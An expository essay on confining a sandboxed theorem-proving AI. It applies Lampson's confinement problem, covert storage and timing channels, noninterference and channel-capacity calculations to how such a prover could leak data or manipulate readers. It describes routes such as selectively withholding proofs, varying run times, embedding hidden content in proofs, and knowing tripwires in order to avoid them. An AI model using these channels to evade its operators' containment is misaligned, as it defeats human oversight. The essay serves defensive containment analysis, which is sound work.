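# Covert channels and the confinement of sandboxed theorem-proving AI

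## What a theorem-proving AI does and what could leak from it

A covert channel is a path for information through something not intended for communication. A program that has no permission to send messages can still fill a disk or finish late, and another program that watches the disk or the clock can learn something from it. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the wider problem of confinement, which is how to constrain a program so that it can pass information only to its caller. Security engineers have spent the fifty years since looking for covert channels, measuring how fast they carry information and trying to reduce that rate.

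The program to confine is the *prover*, an AI system that searches for mathematical proofs. Its operators run it in a sandbox, an environment that cuts a program off from the network and from the rest of the machine. Its only job is to write proofs, which a second program, the *checker*, accepts or rejects. For each question, the checker returns a *verdict* of either "proof accepted" or "no accepted proof". A leak is any information other than the verdict that gets from the prover to someone outside. It might be confidential material that the prover has seen, such as an unpublished problem, or a message the prover composed that could sway a reader.

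### Statements, proofs and the kernel

Mathematicians write proofs for other mathematicians and skip the steps that a reader can fill in. In a formal proof, the author writes the claim (the formal statement) and every step of the argument in a language precise enough for a program to check. Proof assistants are software for writing and checking formal proofs, and Lean is the most important one for AI.

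De Moura, Lean's chief architect, gives a small but complete example of a formal proof in the talk *Lean* (2026). A natural number n is defined as odd if there is some k with n = 2k + 1. The formal statement is "3 is odd", and the proof is a value for k plus an instruction to check the arithmetic. With k = 1 the claim becomes 3 = 3 and Lean accepts the proof. With k = 2 it becomes 3 = 5 and Lean rejects it. The check does not depend on whether the 1 came from a student, a search program or a lucky guess.

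The final check happens in the kernel, a small core that, according to Lean's reference manual, only checks proof terms, which are proofs written out in full in Lean's core logical language. Users rarely write proof terms by hand. They write tactics, which are commands such as "argue by induction" or "finish this by arithmetic", and Lean expands them into proof terms. According to the manual's chapter *Elaboration and Compilation*, a parser reads the text, an elaborator translates it into the core language and runs the tactics along the way, and the kernel checks the result. A tactic can be a large program full of bugs, but if a bug produces a wrong proof term, the kernel rejects it. The guide *Type Checking in Lean 4* therefore classes all tactics as untrusted code. The Rocq Prover, another proof assistant, has the same design, which its manual calls the de Bruijn criterion. The part that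 needs trust is kept small and well delimited, however complex the rest becomes.

The kernel checks whether a proof establishes a statement, but not whether the statement expresses what the mathematician had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and all n ≥ 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement and would reject only an attempted proof. Checking that a formal statement has the intended meaning takes more reading for harder theorems. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom recently proved in Lean, rests on around 5,600 lines of definitions.

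### The working loop

Provers rarely get a proof right on the first try. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately simple system, built at Meta, that keeps a general-purpose language model working on one problem until it succeeds or the money runs out.

1. The model receives a Lean file that contains the formal statement and lacks the proof.
2. It reasons and edits the file. Lean compiles the file after every edit and returns any errors, together with the open goals, a list of what remains to prove. The model can also search Mathlib, the shared library of formalized mathematics, or test a fragment of a proof.
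3. When the model submits the file, or uses up its allotted turns, an external validator compares the proof with the original statement. It rejects placeholders for unfinished steps and any added assumptions.
4. After a rejection, a language model condenses the transcript into a summary of verified progress, failed approaches and useful lemmas. The prover carries on from the current file with that summary in place of the full history.

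The error messages are quite detailed. *OProver* (2026) describes another such system, which passes on the compiler's raw text because a useful correction often depends on the exact names and types in it. One sample message includes a type error where Lean expected a real number and a second error where a tactic for linear inequalities found no contradiction. It also lists the facts available at that point (x ≤ y and y ≤ 0). This information goes to the prover, so it is not a leak in itself, but it does show the prover in detail how the checker behaves.

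Designers already restrict what a prover can submit. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) instructs the model to compile early, read the errors, patch and compile again. When the model submits the main theorem, the system rebuilds the file under the original statement, keeps only the body of the proof and drops any other top-level declarations. This is evidently meant to stop the model from proving a different theorem, but it also leaves less room for material unrelated to the proof. The system also compiles exploratory snippets exactly as the model writes them and returns the raw result.

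### What provers can do in late 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in number theory. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof as correct. Earlier, in September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* had presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. The mathematics was already known, and dozens of Claude agents formalized it in 13 million lines over 11 days.

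Smaller set-ups also do well. The h1 system solved 670 of the 672 undergraduate competition problems in PutnamBench, and Moalla and colleagues consider the other two unsolvable as written. It also solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and settled eight of 236 research conjectures that a public collection listed as open. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model whose weights anyone can download, h1 solved 598 of the PutnamBench problems at an estimated $1.08 each. This result may matter more for confinement, because an operator could run a prover of that quality on a machine with no network connection.

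### Why formal mathematics looks like the easiest case

The idea that mathematics might be suitable work for a dangerous AI predates all of these systems. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, discussed the "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They argued that software for answering everyday factual questions was built in too many different ways to analyse rigorously, and that mathematical software was a better place to start. They also noted that checking a proof often takes far less computation than finding one. They listed controls that earlier writers had proposed for a superintelligent oracle, including physical containment, answers limited to yes or no, and a reset after each question so that the system could not manipulate its user over many answers. Their own research programme was mostly about making mathematical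 software reliable and did not address containment.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made a stronger claim about checking in *Provably Safe Systems*. They argued that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood, and that cheap hardware can validate a proof whatever the aims of the AI that wrote it. Their larger goal was for AI systems to prove that software and machines are safe, but the premise also applies to pure mathematics, and the checks on the Riemann proof support it. The Lean and Mathlib communities did not need to trust Alpöge or Claude, because they isolated the statement in a separate file, confirmed with two tools that the library proved exactly that statement, and ran several independently written checkers on the proof.

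The work also needs no internet access. A prover needs Lean, a copy of Mathlib and a way to search it, all of which fit on an isolated machine. Few other jobs for a capable AI combine an exact question, an answer that anyone can check and so little need for contact with the outside world.

However, Tegmark and Omohundro's guarantee covers only the truth of the theorem, not what else the text of the proof might carry, which is why covert channels matter here. A theorem has many correct proofs, and the kernel does not restrict why the author picks one of them. For example, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a Lean proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. Both versions pass the checks.

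One response is to check the proof and then discard it. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a scheme in which the AI's output goes only to a theorem checker, which outputs a single bit for whether it received a correct proof. The essay extends the idea to every problem in the class NP, meaning yes-or-no questions where a "yes" comes with a certificate that a program can verify efficiently. One bit is about as little information as a useful answer can contain. But it is too little for much of mathematics, because people mostly want to know why a theorem holds. By November 22 Rubinstein had a 265-page draft explaining the Riemann proof for human readers, which nobody could have written from one bit.

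### Sender, boundary and receiver

In a leak, the prover is the sender, and the sandbox and the checker form the boundary. The sandbox limits what the prover can access, and the checker limits what counts as an answer. The boundary is less simple than the odd-number example suggests, because a Lean file is a program that can run arbitrary input and output operations while Lean elaborates it. The Xena post describes putting Anthropic's Fermat code in a sandbox before compiling it, as a precaution against this. For the same reason, the Riemann checks ran on an inert export of the proof, where malicious code in the source files could do nothing.

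The receiver can be a person, such as a mathematician who reads the proof or an operator who sees only verdicts. Sarma and Hay had a human receiver in mind when they worried about manipulation. The receiver can also be a program that processes the prover's output, or one that only shares a machine with the prover and can observe how busy the machine is. A third possible receiver is a later model. De Moura calls Mathlib the dataset that every mathematical AI trains on, so a proof that enters the library may well reach future systems. The summary that h1 passes from one round to the next is also a message from a model to its successor, over a shorter time.

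The verdict, and the proof if anyone keeps it, are legitimate channels. The operators want these outputs from the prover, but the outputs may also carry other information. Anything else a receiver can observe is a possible covert channel.

### Counting bits

If a receiver can distinguish N outcomes, one observation leaks at most log₂ N bits. That is at most 1 bit for two outcomes, 3 bits for eight, and none for one. This limit holds however capable the prover is and whatever code it shares with the receiver, because a code cannot increase the number of outcomes the receiver can distinguish.

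A verdict has two outcomes, so it carries at most 1 bit, and often less. If the statement has no proof and the checker has no fault, the verdict must be "no accepted proof", and the prover can convey nothing through it. If the prover finds a proof, it can convey the full bit by choosing whether to submit or withhold it.

Each additional question multiplies the number of possible outcomes, so the bits add up. The 672 problems of PutnamBench allow 2⁶⁷² patterns of verdicts, which can carry at most 672 bits, or 84 bytes, roughly one line of English text. To use all 672 bits, a prover would have to be free to fail on any subset of the problems, but one that failed on half of an undergraduate competition would look broken by current standards. A prover that withheld exactly two proofs could choose among only 225,456 pairs, or 17.8 bits.

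These figures assume that the receiver sees only verdicts. Moalla and colleagues report much more about their runs, as researchers normally would. Accepted attempts took up to 1,123 rounds of reflection and up to 95 hours of active work, and the proofs ran to as many as 7,124 lines. If the prover could produce any combination of rounds and lines within those ranges, there would be about 8 million possibilities. A receiver who learned both numbers for one solved problem could then get almost 23 bits from them, compared with at most one from the verdict.

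## What confinement requires and whether a prover can meet it

### The customer, the service and the owner

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer on a shared computer running somebody else's program, which Lampson called a service. The customer has to give the service confidential data to work on, and fears that it will pass the data to the program's owner. Operating systems could already keep a service from accessing files that the customer had not opened to it. The open question was how to stop it from passing on the data the customer had given it.

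A service can also harm its customer by doing its job badly, but that leaves wrong answers as evidence, while a leak usually leaves no trace.

Lampson wanted to be able to confine an arbitrary program so that it could not leak while confined, though some programs might not work under confinement. On this view, the operating system imposes confinement on a program while it runs, regardless of its code.

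The note lists seven ways a service could leak data. It could remember the data until its owner next called it. It could write the data to a permanent file, put it in a temporary file that the owner checks from time to time, or send the owner a message. It could hide information in the bill, since the owner gets a copy. It could use file locks, which stop two programs from using a file at once and so let one program notice what another is doing. It could also vary how heavily it uses the machine, and a program running alongside could observe the change in performance.

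Lampson sorted the channels in these examples into three kinds:

- Storage channels use anything the operating system keeps that the service can change and another program can read, including files and locks.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill.
- Covert channels are things nobody intended for communication at all, such as the load on the machine.

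Security engineers have since widened the last term, so that storage channels now count as covert channels too.

For a prover, the customer is whoever poses the formal statement, and the service is the prover. The owner is harder to identify. A company that runs the model on its own servers and charges for usage fits Lampson's description exactly, but it also receives the problem directly, so there is little left to confine. Lampson noted that a service can signal to its owner through the resources it uses if the owner pays for them, and that the customer can prevent this by paying instead. An operator who downloads a model and runs it on an isolated machine receives no bill, so this channel is absent. The remaining receivers are those already in the working loop, namely readers of the proof, other programs on the machine, and later models.

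### Lampson's rules, applied to a prover

Lampson's first condition is that a confined program must be memoryless, meaning it cannot keep information from one call to the next. A language model with fixed weights can meet this condition if its operators wipe its working files after each question. The model still retains what it learned in training, but no information about earlier customers.

Two ordinary ways of improving a prover break the rule. One is to let it save lemmas for reuse. A lemma it saved while working on one mathematician's unpublished problem could then appear in a proof for somebody else. The other is to train the model on its own successful proofs, which puts traces of past problems into the weights, where they are much harder to inspect or delete than in a file.

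How restrictive the rule is depends on what counts as a call. The summary that h1 passes between rounds is harmless if the whole problem is one call and the operators delete the summary at the end. They could even treat the 11-day Fermat formalization as one call. The rule is much more restrictive for a service that answers many people and is meant to improve with practice. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) similarly concluded in *The AGI Containment Problem* that an advanced AI system being tested should keep no stored data from one test to the next, and that the testers should be able to reset it.

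Lampson assumed that the confined program was memoryless and gave a rule that would then be sufficient for confinement, total isolation: "A confined program shall make no calls on any other program." He called the rule impractical, and current provers break it by calling Lean after every edit. A prover could instead compile nothing and hand over one finished file, but without feedback from Lean it would presumably solve far fewer problems. It would still not be totally isolated, because it would need memory and processor time from the operating system, and Lampson counted such requests as implicit calls.

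Under the next rule, transitivity, a confined program may call another program if that program is trusted or is itself confined. Lean therefore has two roles in a prover's working loop. The copy that the prover uses to try out ideas can run inside the sandbox under the same restrictions as the prover, so subverting it gives the prover no new way out. The final checker reports to the outside world, so the operators cannot confine it in the same way and must trust it, along with the operating system and the sandbox.

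That trust is hard to justify. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) found that every major virtualization and sandboxing product they examined had had critical vulnerabilities discovered in the previous two years. They saw no reason to think that any of these products would withstand a greater-than-human intelligence. They proposed combining several dissimilar containment mechanisms, so that a bug in one would not compromise the whole system.

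Lampson's fourth rule, masking, requires the program to let its caller determine everything it puts into legitimate and covert channels. Lampson admitted that letting customers write their own bills sounds absurd, but pointed out that industrial purchasing already works this way. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer calculates the amount, and the vendor can refuse the order.

The caller of a prover can mask much of its behavior by fixing, before the run starts, how much memory and disk space the prover occupies, how many processors it holds, and when the verdict comes out. An observer then sees the same values on every run, whatever the prover does. The caller cannot mask the verdict or the text of the proof this way, because anyone who knew them in advance would not need a prover.

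The prover must also keep to the caller's specification. Lampson calls ensuring this enforcement and assigns it to the supervisor, the core of the operating system, which might slow the program down or generate spurious disk activity. He thought this was conceptually straightforward but might take a lot of resources. For example, if operators released every verdict after exactly 95 hours, the longest successful run reported for h1, working through the 672 problems of PutnamBench one at a time would take more than seven years, and the machine would probably be idle for most of that time. The operators could buy more machines, or set a shorter deadline and lose some of the hardest proofs.

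### Lipner on storage and time

In a 1975 comment on Lampson's note, Steven Lipner argued that existing access rules could close storage channels with little loss of efficiency. The main example was the *-property, a rule from military computing that stops a program with access to secret data from writing anywhere that less privileged users can read. According to Purdue University's lecture slides *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, Lipner thought that identifying every object in a system that can store information was difficult but possible.

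Even the storage half of the argument needed a correction. Lipner had offered an alternative rule, the "high water mark", which gives a new file the classification of the most secret thing its creator has read. In an informal memo, *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, Saltzer (1975) pointed out that this rule can open a channel of its own. If other programs can detect that a new file exists, whatever its classification, a program can communicate by creating files. The *-property appeared to avoid the problem. With a prover, operators also need to consider whether outsiders can see that something exists, as well as whether they can read it.

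Lipner was much less hopeful about channels that depend on time. Closing such a channel, he wrote, "seems to impose a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in course slides from Portland State University, 2007). He considered showing each program only a virtual time that depends on its own activity, but was unsure whether this was possible, because users also have a sense of time outside the system. According to the Purdue slides, the overall conclusion is that confinement is at least very difficult, and perhaps impossible where programs share physical resources.

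A recollection on Multicians, a site about the early time-sharing system Multics, gives an example of the penalty. To hide how much processor time secret work was using, the scheduler would have had to reserve time slots for that work and leave the processor idle whenever the work did not need them, even while other users waited.

A prover can run on its own computer. Idle time then costs money but does not delay other users, and no other user's program can measure the load. This removes much of the difficulty Lipner described, though observers can still see when the verdict appears.

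For customers who could tolerate some leakage, Lampson suggested limiting the capacity of the covert channels (the rate at which they can carry information), which is easier than enforcement. Legitimate channels can be limited in a similar way. A suitably restricted bill might carry only a few bits or tens of bits, but reducing that to zero would take more far-reaching measures.

This fallback is limited because a bound only applies to channels that somebody has identified. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and treated the examples in the note as a complete list only for the sake of argument. Operators also cannot ignore a channel just because its effect is tiny. Lampson observed that, with a suitable code, information will get through reliably, though perhaps very slowly, as long as the service has some effect on the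 machine's performance.

### Noninterference and the useful verdict

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference, a standard that does not depend on a list of channels. As Rushby (1992) explains in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, one party is noninterfering with another if none of its actions can influence what the other later sees.

The formal version treats the computer as a machine that moves from state to state as the parties perform actions. Let α be any sequence of actions by everyone involved, and let a be a final action in which the observer looks at the result. Let purge(α) be the same sequence with all the prover's actions deleted. The prover does not interfere with the observer if, for every α and every a,

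output of a after α = output of a after purge(α).

In other words, the observer can never tell whether the prover did anything at all.

A single example shows that a useful prover violates this condition. Suppose an outsider submits a provable statement, the prover submits a valid proof, and the outsider reads the verdict "proof accepted". With the prover's action deleted, the outsider would read "no accepted proof". The outputs differ, so the prover has interfered. The same argument applies to any checker that ever accepts a proof from the prover. The condition could be met only if the verdict never depended on what the prover does, and then there would be no reason to run the prover.

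Noninterference can be too strict. Purdue University's slides *Noninterference and Nondeducibility* give the example of a confidential message that one user scrambles with another's random string before an observer receives it. The observer learns nothing about the message, but the arrangement still violates noninterference, because deleting the two users' actions changes what the observer receives. David Sutherland proposed a weaker condition called nondeducibility. Roughly, it requires that an observer can never rule out any possible confidential input from what they see. But a useful verdict fails this test too, because anyone who reads "proof accepted" can rule out the possibility that the prover submitted nothing.

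The definition is still useful for everything other than the verdict. Rushby proves a version of Goguen and Meseguer's "unwinding theorem", which replaces the condition on whole histories with three conditions on single steps. The first move is to group together all states that look the same to the observer. Then one shows that:

1. two states in the same group always give the observer the same output;
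2. the same action, taken from two states in the same group, leads to states that again share a group;
3. no action by the prover moves the machine from one group to another.

Noninterference then follows by induction on the length of the history. In a well-designed system, submitting a valid proof would be the only prover action that breaks the third condition. Engineers could then try to prove that all the prover's other actions satisfy that condition.

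Rushby's main subject is channel-control policies, which fit this arrangement quite well. Such a policy lets information pass from one party to another only through a named intermediary. The standard example is a network encryption device. Message bodies must go through the encryption unit, headers must go through a bypass so that the network can route the messages, and nothing may travel from the plaintext side to the network any other way. For a prover, the corresponding policy is that its actions can affect the outside only if the checker acts in between. Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt to formalize such policies was incorrect, and Haigh and Young gave the first satisfactory treatment several years later.

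A channel-control policy limits where information can flow, but not how much. A checker that forwarded the entire proof would satisfy the policy, as would one that returned a single bit. Rushby treats what such intermediaries must do as a separate problem. The proof that a system enforces the policy also covers only the outputs included in the model, so it doesn't cover timing if an engineer leaves out how long each step takes.

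*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) makes a related exception. It defines a small programming language for AI agents that call tools and read untrusted data, and proves a noninterference theorem for it. The theorem is "termination-insensitive", meaning that it does not cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. This omission is minor for many applications but large for a prover, because most of the information in a prover's verdict is whether an answer ever arrives.

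### Data, influence and knowledge of the surroundings

Writers on AI adopted Lampson's vocabulary but were often concerned with a different danger. The meaning of "confinement" had already shifted within computer security. Boebert and Kain (1996), in *A further note on the confinement problem*, defined it as the ability to limit the damage that malicious or malfunctioning software can do. Babcock and colleagues treat AI boxing, AI containment and AI confinement as synonyms. The operators of a prover might want to keep data inside the sandbox, limit the prover's influence on people outside, or limit what the prover learns about its surroundings.

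Lampson's note is about keeping data secret. For a prover, that data could be an unpublished conjecture or a company's private library of proofs. If the prover works on a famous open problem and has access only to public mathematics, there may be no secret to protect, and Lampson's problem largely disappears.

The second concern, influence, does not depend on secrets, because the prover could compose a persuasive or deceptive message on its own. Lampson's framework offers little help with this concern because it allows a confined program to send anything to its caller. That makes sense when the caller supplied the data, but if the danger is manipulation, the caller is the person at risk.

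Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, addressed this danger directly. The paper took up the philosopher David Chalmers's problem of how to keep a superintelligent system "leakproof", defined an AI confinement problem and proposed a protocol for a more secure environment. According to Babcock and colleagues, it also classified levels of communication by how much information they share, introduced "safe questions", and considered how an AI might manipulate its operators. It suggested allowing only yes-or-no answers. Yampolskiy claimed only that the protocol might delay the harmful effects of such a system while people benefited from it. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, notes that this line of work restricts a single agent and does not address agents that coordinate with one another.

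The third concern is information that flows inward. Babcock and colleagues distinguish between information that operators should withhold from an AI and information that it could use to manipulate people. One of their examples is the tripwire, an alarm that shuts a system down if it behaves dangerously. A system that knows which tripwires exist has a better chance of avoiding them, so Babcock and colleagues suggest hiding the details behind internal security boundaries. They also explain that disconnecting a machine from the internet is insufficient because it does not stop the system from interfering with its tests, its monitors or the hardware it runs on.

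For a prover, this inward flow includes the compiler's detailed error messages. Lampson's rules do not restrict this flow, because the customer in the 1973 note had no reason to hide the computer from the service. Operators could send shorter error messages, but the prover would then probably find fewer proofs.

A safeguard that helps with one of these aims may not help with another, and may even undermine it. A one-bit verdict limits leaks and persuasion but does not affect what the prover learns while it works. Having a person check every proof for hidden data might prevent leaks, but it exposes that person to whatever the prover wrote.

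Babcock and colleagues see containment as a temporary way to test systems safely while researchers develop more robust properties, such as a willingness to let people correct the system. Their guidelines distinguish light, medium and heavy containment. Under heavy containment, the AI should be unable to send any message complex enough to manipulate people. A prover that returns only verdicts comes close to meeting this standard. It is also one of the few systems that would still be useful under it, so its operators might reasonably keep it confined permanently.

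### Does undecidability rule out confinement?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment is impossible in principle. The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

The argument supposes, for contradiction, that somebody has written a procedure called Harm, which takes any program and input and correctly predicts whether running them will harm humans. It then goes as follows:

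1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Build a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm exactly when T stops on I.
4. Harm could therefore tell us whether T stops on I, for any T and I.
5. Turing proved that no procedure can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

To apply the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that such a system can simulate any program on any input and has at least one harmful action available. They count it as containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it run otherwise. Since this requires predicting harm, they conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

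The proof is correct, but it rules out only a single method that works for every possible program. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this when they explain that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the problem. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, makes the same point about the proof's scope, although he argues at length that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. Particular cases can still be easy. No procedure can decide for every program whether it halts, but a program that prints one word and exits clearly does.

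Lampson's 1973 note also aims to confine arbitrary programs, but it is compatible with the theorem because its method doesn't depend on predicting what a program will do. Alfonseca and colleagues need to know whether a program will cause harm before they decide whether to let it run. A sandbox applies the same restrictions to every program, even though some harmless ones will stop working. The operators need to verify only the sandbox and the checker, which are particular programs whose designers can choose a structure that makes them easier to analyse.

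Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that formal verification works for highly restricted programs and inputs, but say it cannot help with superintelligence, because a superintelligent machine would have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They think machines need such freedom to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. They may be right about those problems, but a prover takes a formal statement as its input and can do work that people value without any sensors.

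Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) respond in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* by proposing that developers build guarantees into the architecture, rather than trying to establish them for an arbitrary finished system. Their 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, describes a simple construction that works with any model that is certain to halt. The model's output goes to a "judge", a program that approves or rejects it. If the judge rejects the output, the system substitutes a default output that the judge is known to approve. The combined system therefore never produces an output that the judge would reject, and proving this doesn't require understanding the model.

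A prover with a checker already looks much like this construction, with the checker as the judge and "no accepted proof" as the default. But provers run a model in a loop, and Melo and colleagues point out that a model that always halts can lose this guarantee when looped. They suggest a global counter that forces a stop after a fixed number of steps. A limit on turns or total running time would serve the same purpose.

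Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. Mathematics has a very good judge of whether a proof is valid, but not of whether a valid proof contains a hidden message, and the construction guarantees only what the judge can test. The judge also examines only the output, so a prover that always passed could still send information by varying how long it took to answer.

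## How the size of a leak is measured

A prover can send information by varying how long it takes to run. The amount depends on how many running times the receiver can tell apart and how much those times vary for other reasons. If the receiver can distinguish N running times, each run can send at most log₂ N bits. Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of information gives a more exact figure by allowing for noise, and security analysts have applied it to covert channels since the late 1970s.

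### Capacity

Shannon's theory describes a channel by its input X, which the sender chooses, and its output Y, which the receiver sees. In a noisy channel, the same input can produce different outputs. Entropy measures how uncertain the output is:

H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y), summed over all possible outputs y.

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, a yes-or-no outcome that comes up "yes" one time in five has 0.72 bits, and a certain outcome has none. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the output that remains for someone who already knows the input, so it measures the noise. Subtracting it leaves the mutual information, which is the average number of bits that an output carries about the input:

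I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

The sender can change the mutual information by using some inputs more often than others. The capacity C is the highest value the sender can reach this way. Shannon proved that suitable codes can send a long message at any rate below C with as few errors as the sender likes, and that no code can do this above C.

Suppose a prover has a 50% chance of proving each problem it receives and must answer each one before it sees the next. If it withholds its proofs, the receiver always reads "no accepted proof". If it submits whatever it finds, the receiver reads "proof accepted" half the time. The mutual information is highest when the prover submits whatever it finds on 40% of the problems and withholds on the rest. The receiver then sees an acceptance on 20% of all problems, so H(Y) is 0.72 bits. The verdict is a coin flip on the 40%, so noise accounts for 0.40 of those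 bits. The capacity is therefore 0.32 bits per problem, about a third of the 1 bit suggested by counting the two verdicts.

A sender that doesn't know the best frequencies loses very little by using both inputs equally often. A prover willing to submit on half of the problems would still send 0.31 bits per problem. Moskowitz and Miller (1992), in *The Channel Capacity of a Certain Noisy Timing Channel*, cite a general result that in any channel with two inputs and no memory of past uses, a sender that uses both inputs equally often gets at least 94% of the capacity.

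Millen related capacity to noninterference in *Covert Channel Capacity* (1987), showing that if one user is noninterfering with another, the mutual information between them is zero, provided that the first user acts independently of everyone else. The converse is false. In Millen's counterexample, a sender, a receiver and a third user can each flip the single bit that a machine holds. If the third user is equally likely to flip it an odd or an even number of times, the receiver learns nothing about the sender, even though the sender's flips change what the receiver sees. If the receiver knows what the third user did, each look at the machine gives the receiver 1 bit of information about the sender. If the receiver can predict with 90% confidence whether the third user's flips were odd or even, each look gives 0.53 bits.

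The estimated capacity of a channel depends on what the analyst assumes about other activity on the machine. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), which the US National Computer Security Center published for developers, recommends assuming that there is none. Noise from other programs can cut a channel's rate by up to about 75%, but those programs may not be running when the sender needs the channel. This is the right assumption for a prover that has a computer to itself, since there are no other users to create noise.

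### A fixed filter at the exit

In a noiseless channel, H(Y|X) is zero, so the capacity is the logarithm of the number of outputs the receiver could see. Counting outputs therefore gives the exact capacity when there is no noise and an upper bound when there is.

A second rule, the data-processing inequality, makes counting much more useful. If somebody computes Z from Y alone, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

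Later processing can lose information about the input but cannot add any. The final output also cannot carry more information than the logarithm of the number of values it can take. If everything leaves through a filter with a fixed set of outputs, an analyst can therefore bound the leak without knowing anything about what happened before the filter.

Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, applies this to AI agents that call outside tools. A filter between the language model and the tools reduces each request to the permission it needs, and refuses the request if that permission is not on a declared list D. There are |D| + 1 possible results, so each request carries at most log₂(|D| + 1) bits, or 3.46 bits for a list of ten permissions. Metere gets this bound without modeling the language model itself. The bound covers only which permission the agent used, so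 an analyst must also count any details of the request that get through, such as the name of a file.

A proof checker either accepts or rejects, so each verdict leaks at most 1 bit, however long the submitted proof is. But if the checker announces acceptance as soon as it finishes, the time of the announcement can also carry information. With a 95-hour limit and a receiver who notes only the hour, there are 96 possible outcomes (acceptance in any of the 95 hours, or no acceptance), so the leak is at most log₂ 96 ≈ 6.6 bits.

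### When some symbols take longer than others

Comparing channels requires a measure of bits per unit of time, because one use might take a millisecond and another a day. If every symbol takes the same time, the analyst divides the bits per use by that time. Otherwise, as Moskowitz and Kang (1994) explain in *Covert Channels*, the capacity per unit of time is the maximum of I(X;Y)/E(T), where E(T) is the average time per symbol. The sender faces a trade-off, since short symbols save time but a message made up only of the shortest symbol carries no information. Moskowitz and Kang also object to calling this figure "bandwidth", as security documents habitually do. In communications engineering, bandwidth is the range of frequencies a signal occupies, and capacity depends on it.

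In 1989 Millen published a method for calculating the capacity of noiseless channels of this kind, and Gligor's guide recommends it. It works as follows:

1. List the states the channel can be in, such as "table full" and "table not full". For each symbol the sender could send in each state, write down the next state and the time taken.
2. Let N_h(t) be the number of different messages that start in state h and take exactly time t. Every such message begins with one symbol and continues with a shorter message, so N_h(t) = Σ N_i(t − T_hi), where T_hi is the time taken to go from state h to state i.
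3. For long messages these numbers grow exponentially, so substitute N_h(t) = A_h xᵗ and solve for x.
4. The capacity is log₂ x for the largest solution x.

The standard example has one state and two symbols. The system answers a query after one tick (an arbitrary unit of time) if the sender leaves it alone, and after two ticks if the sender interferes. A message of length t starts with either a one-tick or a two-tick symbol, so

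N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2).

The number of messages that take t ticks follows the Fibonacci rule, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. One message takes one tick, 2 take two ticks, 3 take three, 5 take four and 89 take ten. Substituting xᵗ for the number of messages gives x² = x + 1, whose positive solution is (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618. The capacity is log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69 bits per tick. The rate approaches this limit fairly slowly, since the 89 ten-tick messages give 0.65 bits per tick.

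To reach 0.69 bits per tick, the sender has to use the short symbol about 62% of the time. Using both symbols equally often gives 1 bit per 1.5 ticks, or 0.67. If the receiver always waits two ticks before asking again, the rate falls to 0.5, the figure that Moskowitz (1990) gives in *Noise Effects Upon A Simple Timing Channel*. The calculation is the same for any unit of time. If the two symbols were a one-hour and a two-hour run of a prover, the capacity would be 0.69 bits per hour, or just under 17 bits per day.

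Noise makes the calculation harder. Moskowitz and Miller analyzed the same channel on a busy machine, where a reply that should take one tick sometimes arrives so late that the receiver mistakes it for the other symbol. With no delays, their formula reduces to Millen's 0.69, and the capacity falls to zero as the delays grow. Only one of the two symbols can be misread, as with the prover that cannot always find a proof, and engineers call such a channel a Z-channel. In *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel* (1996), Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang extended this work to Z-channels whose output symbols take different times, and found that a large class of covert channels has this form.

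### Tsai and Gligor's shortcut

Millen's method requires a state diagram and a numerical solution. In 1988 Tsai and Gligor published a simpler estimate for noiseless channels between two programs that take turns on one processor:

B = b / (T_r + T_s + 2T_cs).

T_s is the average time the sender takes to set the shared variable. T_r is the average time the receiver takes to read it, including any preparation for the next symbol. T_cs is the time the processor takes to switch from one program to the other, which it does twice per symbol. The encoding factor b is usually 1. The estimate assumes that the message contains equal numbers of 0s and 1s and that both take the same time to set.

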